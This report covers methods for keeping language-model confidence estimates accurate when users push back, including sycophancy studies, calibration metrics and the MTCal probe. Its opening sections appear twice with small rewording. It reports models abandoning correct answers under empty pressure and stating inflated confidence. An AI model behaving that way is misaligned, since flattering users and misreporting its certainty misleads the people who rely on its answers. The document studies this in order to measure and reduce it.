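# Elicitation protocols that keep a language model's confidence accurate under user pressure

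## What confidence, calibration and user pressure mean

A large language model, the system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can estimate how likely its own answer is to be right. People use these estimates to decide which answers to accept and which to check, so the estimates are useful only if they track the model's accuracy. They often stop tracking it when a user disagrees with the model. An elicitation protocol is a fixed procedure for obtaining the estimate. It specifies what the model is asked, when it is asked, and what text is in its input at that point.

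Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the model answers Canberra with 80% confidence. The user replies, "I'm sure that's wrong, it's Sydney." The model apologises and answers Sydney with 90% confidence. The user gave no evidence or argument, yet the answer went from right to wrong and the stated confidence rose. The two percentages are for different answers. Being 90% confident in Sydney leaves at most 10% for Canberra, so the model's confidence in its first answer fell from 80% to 10% or less.

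This exchange is invented, but the pattern occurs in experiments. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, factual questions and then sent it persuasive follow-up messages. Calibration got worse on all three question sets. In an average of 23.7% of the conversations where confidence rose, the model switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one.

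Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. In *Are You Sure?* (2023), Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues challenged ten models with phrases like the title. The models changed 46% of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by 17%. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues saw assistants abandon correct answers even after stating high confidence in them. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) that confidence stated in words was often better calibrated than the models' own probabilities. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that newer models still changed their answers in 4–11% of cases after "Are you sure?" and in 15–34% after an explicit false claim.

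### Four confidence signals

Stated confidence is the probability or rating a model gives in words when asked how sure it is. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to add phrases such as "90% confidence" to its answers, and later papers usually call this verbalized confidence. Anyone who can send the model a message can obtain it, but the figure is generated text like the rest of the reply, and it tends to be too high. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled three models on mathematics problems and found that fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 50%, and that wrong answers got high figures too.

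Sequence likelihood comes from the model's token probabilities. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. For an answer *r* of |*r*| tokens, Zhang and colleagues compute

$$c = \exp\left(\frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{t=1}^{|r|}\log p(w_t \mid w_{<t})\right),$$

where *w*ₜ is the token at position *t* and *w*₍<ₜ₎ is all the text before it. This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a long answer does not score low merely for being long. The method needs access to those probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide. A low score can also have a harmless cause, because the model may be splitting its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington".

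P(True) turns the rating into a true-or-false question. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) describes a procedure in which the model first proposes an answer. A further prompt then shows it the question and that answer, and asks whether the answer is correct. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "true". Kadavath and colleagues note that a model in their setup had no way to distinguish text it had written from text someone else supplied, which matters when a conversation also contains the user's answer.

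Self-consistency estimates confidence without asking the model for a rating. The researcher puts the same question to the model several times, with random variation switched on, and counts the share of answers that agree with the one being scored, so eight matches in ten give 80%. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) cautions that this share measures how strongly the model favours its answer, not the probability that the answer is correct. A model with a firm misconception will repeat it ten times out of ten. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), the correlation between agreement and correctness was positive in all twelve test conditions but never exceeded 0.6.

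### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain it by counting: of 100 predictions made at a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right. It is therefore a property of a set of answers, and nobody can check it on one. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts *n* answers into *M* groups, or bins, by confidence, and compares each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

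$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here |*B*ₘ| is the number of answers in bin *m*, so larger bins count for more. An ECE of zero is perfect. In a conversation, computing ECE separately for each turn keeps a well-calibrated first turn from hiding a badly calibrated second one.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of the average confidence. Most papers measure it with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none.

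The Brier score takes the error answer by answer. With confidence *c*ᵢ and outcome *z*ᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - z_i)^2.$$

Lower is better. Canberra at 80% contributes (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and Sydney at 90% contributes (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81.

User pressure can move ECE and discrimination in opposite directions. In the invented example below, a model answers ten questions, and after each answer the user says only "I don't think so." The model changes two right answers to wrong ones and reports lower confidence on all ten.

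| Question | Confidence before | Answer before | Confidence after | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | right | 50% | right |
| 2 | 90% | right | 50% | right |
| 3 | 90% | right | 30% | right |
| 4 | 90% | right | 50% | wrong |
| 5 | 90% | right | 30% | wrong |
| 6 | 70% | right | 30% | right |
| 7 | 70% | wrong | 50% | wrong |
| 8 | 70% | wrong | 50% | wrong |
| 9 | 70% | wrong | 30% | wrong |
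| 10 | 70% | wrong | 30% | wrong |

Before the pressure, all five answers given at 90% confidence are correct, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10. Only one of the five answers at 70% is correct, a gap of 0.50. The bins are the same size, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of the two gaps, 0.30. After the pressure, two of the five answers at 50% confidence are correct, as are two of the five at 30%. Both gaps are 0.10, so ECE is 0.10 too.

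| Invented example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 40% |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.21 | 0.25 |

The user's empty objection improved the model's ECE by two thirds, because the overconfident model became less confident about everything, which brought its average confidence down to its average accuracy. But before the objection, someone who accepted only the answers at 90% confidence would have had five right answers and no wrong ones. After it, no confidence cut-off picks out right answers better than chance.

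The Brier score catches the damage, and a standard decomposition due to Murphy shows where it lies:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \bar{z}(1-\bar{z})$$

Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy within bins. Resolution is how far the bins' accuracies spread around the overall accuracy, $\bar{z}$. In the example, the sum goes from 0.13 − 0.16 + 0.24 to 0.01 − 0 + 0.24, as the reliability term falls almost to zero and resolution falls to zero.

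Real models show the same split without any user pressure. Wang and colleagues trained a model with a reward for low Brier error. Its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise, because the model was only shifting between a few habitual confidence values. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports three signals with ECEs between 0.036 and 0.043, too close to rank, yet a signal based on behavioural consensus had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence. The pooled figures cover somewhat different questions for each signal. An ECE reported without AUROC or a Brier score is therefore weak evidence that a protocol works.

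### Pressure and evidence

User pressure is an opinion, doubt or contradiction offered without evidence. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) compared how models respond to pressure and to evidence. They applied pressure by naming a wrong answer and asking whether the model was sure, and supplied evidence as a reference note relevant to the question. Pressure turned 70.5% of Llama 3.1 8B's right answers wrong, and evidence turned 60.7% of its wrong answers right. For Qwen3 8B, the most resistant to pressure of the four models, the rates were 17.1% and 53.7%.

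A model that kept its first answer and first confidence whatever the user said would bring the first rate down to zero, but the second rate would be zero as well. Training a model to resist pressure can have a milder form of this effect. When Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to hold on to correct answers, its yielding on a fact-checking dataset fell by 32.9 percentage points, but its use of genuine evidence fell by about 50 points. This trade-off is common but not inevitable. On another dataset, of questions about obscure people and things, the same kind of training reduced yielding and increased the use of genuine evidence.

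Users are also sometimes right. Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024), in *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, asked four models to predict how conversations would turn out and added a user's suggestion to the prompt. Accuracy rose by 18 to 42 percentage points, depending on the model, when every suggestion was correct, and fell by 21 to 45 points when every suggestion was wrong. A model that ignored suggestions would avoid the losses but also miss the gains. The similar size of the gains and losses suggests that the models mostly followed the user in both cases, so I would not attribute the gains to good judgement.

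## What confidence, calibration and user pressure mean

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can estimate how likely its own answer is to be right. People use these estimates to decide which answers to accept and which to check, so the estimates help only if they track the model's accuracy. They often stop tracking it when a user disagrees with the model. An elicitation protocol is a fixed procedure for obtaining the estimate, which specifies what question the model gets, when it gets it, and what text it can see then.

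Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia, and it answers Canberra with 80% confidence. The user replies, "I'm sure that's wrong, it's Sydney." The model apologises and answers Sydney with 90% confidence. The user gave no evidence or argument, yet the model has switched from a right answer to a wrong one and reported higher confidence. Because the two percentages are for different answers, the model's confidence in Canberra has fallen from 80% to at most 10%.

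This exchange is invented, but the pattern occurs in experiments. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, sent persuasive follow-up messages to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, after it answered factual questions. Calibration got worse on all three question sets. In an average of 23.7% of the conversations in which confidence rose, the model switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one.

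Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) challenged ten models with phrases such as "Are you sure?"; the models changed 46% of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by 17%. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) saw assistants abandon correct answers even after stating high confidence in them. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that newer models still changed their answers in 4–11% of cases after "Are you sure?" and in 15–34% after an explicit false claim. On calibration, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found in *Just Ask for Calibration* that confidence stated in words was often better calibrated than the models' own probabilities.

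### Four confidence signals

Stated confidence is the probability or rating a model gives in words when someone asks how sure it is. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, trained GPT-3 to add phrases such as "90% confidence" to its answers, and later papers usually call this verbalized confidence. Anyone who can send the model a message can obtain it. But the figure is generated text, like the rest of the reply, and it tends to be high. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled three models on a set of training problems and found that fewer than 5% of responses gave a confidence below 50%, and that wrong answers got high figures too.

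Sequence likelihood comes from the model's token probabilities. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. For an answer $r$ of $|r|$ tokens, Zhang and colleagues compute

$$c = \exp\left(\frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{t=1}^{|r|}\log p(w_t \mid w_{<t})\right),$$

where $w_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $w_{<t}$ is all the text before it. This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a long answer does not score low merely for being long. The method needs access to those probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide. A low score can also have a harmless cause, because the model may be splitting its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington".

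P(True) turns the rating into a true-or-false question. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), the model first proposes an answer. A second prompt then shows it the question and that answer, and asks whether the answer is correct. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "true". Kadavath and colleagues note that in their setup a model could not tell text it had written from text supplied by someone else, which matters when the conversation also contains the user's answer.

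Self-consistency measures confidence without asking the model for a rating. The researcher puts the same question to the model several times, with random variation switched on, and counts the share of answers that agree with the one under test, so eight matches in ten give 80%. This share measures how strongly the model favours its answer. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) cautions that it is not the probability that the answer is correct. A model with a firm misconception may repeat it all ten times. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), the correlation between agreement and correctness was positive in all twelve test conditions but never exceeded 0.6.

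### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain it by counting: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right. It is therefore a property of a set of answers, and nobody can check it on one. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts $n$ answers into $M$ groups, or bins, by confidence, and compares each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

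$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, so larger bins count for more. An ECE of zero is perfect. In a conversation, researchers can compute ECE separately for the answers at each turn, so that a well-calibrated first turn doesn't hide a badly calibrated second one.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. A common measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none.

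The Brier score takes the error answer by answer. With confidence $c_i$ and outcome $z_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - z_i)^2.$$

Lower is better. Canberra at 80% contributes (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and Sydney at 90% contributes (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81.

ECE can improve while discrimination gets worse, as the ten invented answers below illustrate. After each answer, the user says only "I don't think so." The model then changes two right answers to wrong ones and lowers every confidence figure.

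| Question | Confidence before | Answer before | Confidence after | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | right | 50% | right |
| 2 | 90% | right | 50% | right |
| 3 | 90% | right | 30% | right |
| 4 | 90% | right | 50% | wrong |
| 5 | 90% | right | 30% | wrong |
| 6 | 70% | right | 30% | right |
| 7 | 70% | wrong | 50% | wrong |
| 8 | 70% | wrong | 50% | wrong |
| 9 | 70% | wrong | 30% | wrong |
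| 10 | 70% | wrong | 30% | wrong |

Before the pressure, all five answers at 90% confidence are right, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10. Only one of the five answers at 70% is right, a gap of 0.50. The bins are the same size, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is the plain average of the two gaps, 0.30. After the pressure, two of the five answers at 50% confidence are right, as are two of the five at 30%. Both gaps are 0.10, so ECE is also 0.10.

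| Invented example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 40% |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.21 | 0.25 |

The user's empty objection made an overconfident model less confident about everything, which happened to bring its average confidence down to its average accuracy. This cut its ECE by two thirds, but it also made the confidence scores less useful. Before the objection, someone who accepted only the answers at 90% confidence would have had five right answers and no wrong ones, whereas afterwards no cut-off does better than accepting answers at random.

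The Brier score catches the damage, and a standard breakdown, the Murphy decomposition, shows where it lies:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \bar{z}(1-\bar{z})$$

Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy within bins. Resolution measures how far the bins' accuracies spread around the overall accuracy, $\bar{z}$. In the example, the sum goes from 0.13 − 0.16 + 0.24 to 0.01 − 0 + 0.24, so the gaps nearly close but resolution falls to zero.

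Real models show a similar split without any user pressure. Wang and colleagues trained a model with a reward that penalised Brier error. Its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise, because the model was only shifting between a few habitual confidence values. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), three signals had pooled ECEs between 0.036 and 0.043, which are too close to rank and cover different questions for each signal. Yet a signal built on behavioural consensus had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence. An ECE reported without an AUROC or a Brier score is therefore weak evidence that a protocol works.

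### Pressure and evidence

User pressure is an opinion, a doubt or a contradiction that comes without evidence. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) test how models respond to pressure and to evidence. They apply pressure by naming a wrong answer and asking the model whether it is sure, and they provide evidence as a reference note that bears on the question. Averaged over four datasets, pressure turned 70.5% of Llama 3.1 8B's right answers wrong, and evidence turned 60.7% of its wrong answers right. For Qwen3 8B, the most resistant to pressure of the four models, the rates were 17.1% and 53.7%.

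A model that kept its first answer and first confidence whatever the user said would have a first rate of zero, but its second rate would also be zero. Training a model to resist pressure can have a milder form of this effect. When Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to hold on to correct answers, its yielding on a fact-checking dataset fell by 32.9 percentage points, but its use of genuine evidence fell by about 50. This trade-off is common but not inevitable, since the same kind of training improved both on a dataset of questions about lesser-known subjects.

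Users are also sometimes right. Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024), in *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, asked four models to predict how conversations would turn out and added a user's suggestion to the prompt. Depending on the model, accuracy rose by 18 to 42 percentage points when every suggestion was correct and fell by 21 to 45 when every suggestion was wrong. A model that ignored suggestions would avoid these losses but also miss the gains. However, the gains are poor evidence of good judgement, because their similarity in size to the losses suggests that the models mostly followed the user in both cases.

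Even an empty challenge may do some good by prompting the model to check its work. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that models corrected their own errors after such challenges when they had room to reason before replying. However, *Not One Belief* (2026) found that empty challenges made models change correct answers to wrong ones but never the reverse. The permitted reply length may explain part of the disagreement.

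A model can also resist pressure too much by lowering its confidence in an answer because the user favors it, which still lets the user set its confidence. In *BeliefScope*, Guo and Cui (2026) used 36 scenarios and separately varied whether the prompt contained a relevant new fact and whether a stakeholder pushed for a conclusion. Comparing the versions shows which of the two changed the model's response. In a smaller set of the scenarios, they added instructions meant to change how models respond to pressure, and found that some of the apparent resistance was movement away from whatever the stakeholder wanted.

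The goal is confidence that tracks accuracy. When a message brings evidence, the model's confidence should change by about as much as the evidence warrants. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes sycophancy on factual questions as updating more than the user's belief warrants. Even without reasons, an opinion from someone who is usually right is some evidence.

### The choices in a protocol

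Every protocol has to specify when the model should state its confidence. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) has the model write down its claims, evidence and confidence before it reads the user's next message. Smaller differences in timing also matter. For GPT-3.5 on trivia questions, Tian and colleagues measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.068 when the model gave its answer and confidence together, and 0.131 when it gave its confidence in a second step.

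Measured confidence also depends on the text the model sees. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it when they read its token probabilities. Across five models and four datasets, the average score rose from 0.149 after a bare question to 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, and AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757, though no user had objected to anything. Researchers who also change the prompt's wording in a before-and-after comparison may therefore mistake a prompt effect for the effect of pressure. As a related precaution, Sharma and colleagues asked for confidence separately and deleted that exchange from the conversation before continuing.

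The choice of signal depends partly on access, since stated confidence can be collected without the token probabilities that sequence likelihood requires. It also depends on which answer the protocol should score. Once a model has switched from Canberra to Sydney, a protocol can score the old answer, the new one or both. An answer supplied to the model is hard to rate. Kim and Kang found that stated confidence barely distinguished a correct supplied answer from a plausible wrong one.

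Finally, protocols differ in how many model calls they need. A model can state its confidence in the same reply as its answer, which requires no extra call. P(True) takes one more call. Self-consistency takes one call per sample, and Tian and colleagues used ten samples after finding that twenty didn't meaningfully improve GPT-3.5's results. Some protocols use a call for a fresh context, a new request that leaves out the earlier conversation. This removes the user's opinion, along with any evidence the user had offered.

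## Common confidence measures before and after persuasion

Zhang and colleagues tested five confidence measures before and after a user objected to the model's answer. They used three publicly downloadable models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B). The questions called for short factual answers and came from TriviaQA (trivia), SciQ (science exam questions) and NQ (real search queries).

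Each conversation starts with the question alone. A system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of the model's input) limits every reply to one to four words and forbids explanations. After the model answers, the researchers reply with a message picked at random from a list of eight, such as "Are you certain about that?" or "That is a stupid response! Think before you answer." One of the eight includes an answer to the question, and none includes evidence. GPT-3.5 judges whether each of the model's answers is correct. A conversation runs for at most five turns and ends early if the model changes its answer.

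The limit on reply length probably makes the pressure more damaging because it leaves models no room to reason. In *Room to Reconsider*, models corrected their own errors after empty challenges when they had that room.

For each turn T, Zhang and colleagues compute ECE from the answers at that turn only, and call the result ECE@T. They report it in percentage points, so 6.43 is the same as 0.0643 on the scale from 0 to 1. Four of the measures are sequence likelihood, self-consistency, stated confidence and P(True), and at turn 2 the model's input for each of them contains the whole conversation, including the objection. The remaining measure, Platt scaling, corrects the sequence likelihood $c$ with an S-shaped curve:

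$$\hat{c} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(ac+b)}}$$

The researchers fit $a$ and $b$ to answers they already know to be right or wrong. The table gives the error at turn 1 and turn 2.

| Model and questions | Sequence likelihood | Platt scaling | Self-consistency | Stated confidence | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TriviaQA | 6.43 → 26.41 | 12.93 → 26.44 | 19.77 → 28.10 | 21.96 → 41.72 | 22.87 → 32.47 |
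| Llama, SciQ | 7.32 → 21.56 | 10.03 → 13.36 | 32.98 → 30.10 | 15.12 → 32.09 | 18.19 → 22.37 |
| Llama, NQ | 24.12 → 34.97 | 20.65 → 33.81 | 20.94 → 21.79 | 41.67 → 51.12 | 32.75 → 43.53 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 24.10 → 33.38 | 17.22 → 28.89 | 15.04 → 25.51 | 43.58 → 58.23 | 31.38 → 38.27 |
| Qwen, SciQ | 12.09 → 24.16 | 7.89 → 10.26 | 21.37 → 24.20 | 20.16 → 35.48 | 17.94 → 21.99 |
| Qwen, NQ | 34.11 → 49.51 | 32.02 → 40.09 | 25.03 → 28.35 | 33.94 → 45.75 | 40.54 → 56.30 |
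| Gemma, TriviaQA | 10.20 → 15.46 | 9.31 → 9.99 | 30.71 → 36.22 | 26.41 → 30.92 | 25.72 → 27.40 |
| Gemma, SciQ | 15.02 → 21.08 | 16.75 → 18.81 | 44.27 → 47.41 | 14.96 → 19.83 | 14.66 → 19.36 |
| Gemma, NQ | 22.43 → 26.15 | 18.39 → 21.55 | 20.43 → 21.67 | 48.11 → 47.39 | 44.37 → 43.63 |
| Average of the nine rows | 17.3 → 28.1 | 16.1 → 22.6 | 25.6 → 29.3 | 29.5 → 40.3 | 27.6 → 33.9 |

The error rose in 42 of the 45 comparisons. For Llama on TriviaQA, it rose from 6.43 to 26.41 for sequence likelihood and from 21.96 to 41.72 for stated confidence. Averaged over the five measures and three question sets, the error rose by about 10 points for Llama and Qwen, but by about 3 for Gemma.

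Stated confidence had the largest average error at both turns. Even at turn 1, it was worse calibrated than sequence likelihood in seven of the nine rows. Tian and colleagues found that stated confidence was often the better calibrated of the two, but their models included larger ones such as GPT-3.5. Small models may be worse at stating their confidence as a number.

Self-consistency looks more robust than the other measures. Its error rose by 3.6 points on average, against 10.8 for sequence likelihood, and it rose least in four of the nine rows. But it often starts out badly calibrated, and it was the worst measure at turn 1 in four rows. This bad start may explain some of its stability. Other measures have low Brier scores for Gemma on SciQ, which suggests that Gemma gets most of these questions right. If so, its self-consistency error of 44.27 must come mainly from confidence that is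 too low, because overconfidence alone can't produce an error larger than the share of wrong answers. When confidence is too low, a drop in accuracy brings the two closer, so ECE can hold steady or improve. Samples drawn after the objection also share it as context, so they can agree because of the objection rather than because the answer is right.

Platt scaling had the lowest average error at turn 2, but its results were uneven. It cut Qwen's turn-2 error on SciQ from 24.16 to 10.26, yet for Llama on TriviaQA it doubled the turn-1 error and left the turn-2 error unchanged. The method applies the same curve at every turn, so it can't be correct both before and after an objection if answers with a likelihood of 0.9 are right 85% of the time before it and 50% of the time after.

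When the researchers pooled all turns for Llama on TriviaQA, the error of sequence likelihood was only 9.36, which hides most of the damage at turn 2. Zhang and colleagues prove that confidence that is calibrated at every turn is also calibrated overall:

$$P(\text{right}\mid c)=\sum_t P(\text{right}\mid c,t)\,P(t\mid c)=c\sum_t P(t\mid c)=c$$

The reverse does not hold, because overconfidence at one turn can cancel out underconfidence at another.

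These increases in ECE, the gap between confidence and accuracy, have two possible causes. Accuracy fell because Llama changed far more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, which widens the gap even if confidence stays the same. Confidence may also have risen. Separating the two effects requires keeping the answers fixed and changing only how confidence is measured.

### Scoring the later answer against the question alone

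In a comparison close to this, Zhang and colleagues computed the sequence likelihood of the model's answer from each turn in a fresh context that contained only the original question. They do not name the question set, but other figures in the comparison match their TriviaQA results for Llama and Qwen. The left column repeats the turn-2 error on TriviaQA with the conversation in context.

| Model | Turn 2, with conversation | Turn 1, question alone | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
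|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 26.41 | 7.56 | 8.13 | 8.25 | 7.00 | 9.42 |
| Qwen | 33.38 | 23.58 | 24.65 | 23.20 | 20.38 | 22.89 |
| Gemma | 15.46 | 9.17 | 10.28 | 10.95 | 11.34 | 10.66 |

Llama's error stays between 7.0 and 9.4 across all five turns. If the answers are the same in both comparisons, so is their accuracy, and the 18-point difference between 26.41 and 8.13 must come from the confidence figures. Measuring Llama's confidence inside the conversation inflates it.

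In the example from the start of the report, the user's message "it's Sydney" puts the word Sydney in the model's input, and the model then gives it a high probability as the next answer. Given only the question about Australia's capital, the model gives Sydney a low probability because it gives Canberra a higher one. Scoring with the question alone therefore gives a low score to an answer that the model adopted under pressure, as it should.

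This doesn't repair the answer. The model has still replied Sydney, and the low score only warns whoever reads it. (Asking a copy that has not seen the user's opinion to make its own decision is a different protocol.)

Removing the conversation also doesn't repair a signal that was badly calibrated to begin with. It reduced Qwen's error by about 9 points at turn 2, but the error stays above 20 throughout because it was 23.58 before anyone objected. Getting usable confidence from Qwen also requires correcting its likelihoods. Apricot, an earlier method, does this by training a separate small language model on the text of questions and answers. Without the conversation as input, it kept Qwen's error between 10.0 and 11.8.

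The comparison covers only sequence likelihood and Apricot, so it leaves open whether stated confidence or P(True) would recover in the same way. It also doesn't measure discrimination. The text that the researchers removed contained only pressure, so removing it lost no useful information. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026), by contrast, studies conversations in which every turn supplies information that narrows down the answer, so confidence should rise as the information arrives. Scoring the final answer against the first message alone would discard what the later turns added.

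The protocol takes only one extra pass through the model per answer, but the user must be able to obtain token probabilities for a text of their choice. It also needs an answer with no surrounding text. Zhang and colleagues forced their models to reply in a few words. In an ordinary chat, the model might reply "You're right, I apologise, it's Sydney". That sentence is an unlikely response to the bare question whatever city it names, so someone would first have to extract "Sydney" and score it alone.

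### MTCal, a probe trained turn by turn

Zhang and colleagues' solution, MTCal, is a probe, a small network that reads a language model's internal state without changing the model. It takes the conversation into account and learns to correct for its influence.

1. The researchers hold persuasive conversations about questions with known answers. For each answer they record the sequence likelihood and whether the answer is right.
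2. They take all the answers from one turn, sort them into bins by likelihood, and compute the accuracy in each bin. For bin $k$ at turn $t$, with $z_i$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, this is
$$\text{Acc}_{tk}=\frac{1}{|B_{tk}|}\sum_{i\in B_{tk}} z_i$$
Every answer in the bin gets this accuracy as its target.
3. They run the conversation through the language model and collect its last hidden state, the list of numbers that the final layer computes for each token. They average these lists over all tokens to get $\bar{h}$.
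4. A network with two layers turns the average into a confidence, where $\phi$ is a simple non-linear function:
$$c = W_2\,\phi(W_1\bar{h}+b_1)+b_2$$
5. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and $b$ to reduce the squared difference between $c$ and the target, averaged over all turns and conversations.

The targets take this form because ECE can't serve as a training goal directly. Gradient-based training needs a quantity that changes smoothly, but ECE sorts answers into bins and jumps when an answer's confidence crosses a bin boundary. Training on right-or-wrong labels is possible, but Zhang and colleagues argue that it pushes the probe's confidence towards extremes and doesn't guarantee calibration.

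MTCal has separate targets for each turn, so it can map the same likelihood to different confidence levels at different turns, which a single Platt curve can't do. In the invented example above, an answer with a likelihood of 0.9 would get a target near 0.85 at turn 1 and near 0.50 at turn 2.

Averaged over the nine combinations of model and question set, MTCal's error fell from 5.8 at turn 1 to 4.5 at turn 2. For Llama on TriviaQA, it fell from 5.04 to 2.31. Zhang and colleagues also trained a version, DCal, with targets that pooled all the turns, and its average error rose from 8.5 to 15.2. This is good evidence that much of MTCal's advantage comes from its turn-by-turn targets. The claim that MTCal's error stays below 10 at every turn is less certain, because the paper gives Gemma's turn-2 error as 9.15 in one place and 10.15 in another.

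MTCal improves Brier scores much less than it improves ECE. For Llama on TriviaQA, the pooled Brier score was 22.17 with sequence likelihood and 20.01 with MTCal. For Gemma on SciQ, stated confidence had a better Brier score than MTCal (10.73 against 12.17) despite a pooled ECE about four times as high, which suggests that stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better. Zhang and colleagues report no AUROC, so the evidence for MTCal is mainly that it matches confidence to accuracy more closely.

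The probe also has requirements that many users can't meet. For each question set, the researchers used 800 labelled questions to train the probe, 200 to choose its best version, and another 1,000 to test it. The probe also needs access to the model's hidden states, which rules out closed models such as OpenAI's GPT series. Once trained, though, it takes very little extra computation to use, because the model computes those hidden states anyway.

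To see whether the probe transfers, the researchers trained it on TriviaQA and tested it on SciQ and NQ. They report that changing the questions had only a marginal effect and that the probe still clearly beat Platt scaling. This is a fairly mild test, because all three sets consist of short factual questions and the objections came from the same list of eight messages. A harder test would include users who argue at length or who are right.

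Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to choose answers, in a method called ConfChat. For each token, ConfChat takes the five most likely candidates and scores them by a weighted mix of their probability and the probe's confidence. From turn 2 on, it also uses the scores from turn 1, so an answer that the model was confident in at the start can replace the one it would otherwise give after the objection. Accuracy rose by 1.3% on average at turn 1 and stayed fairly stable afterwards. ConfChat did better than reminding the model to be wary of malicious users or writing the likelihood of its earlier answers into the conversation. It needs extra computation, because the probe has to score five candidates for every token.

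### Conversations that end when the answer changes

The researchers stopped a conversation once the model changed its answer, because they considered any later confidence figure to be about a different belief. This is reasonable for their purpose, but it means the results for later turns cover only conversations in which the model had kept its answer until then.

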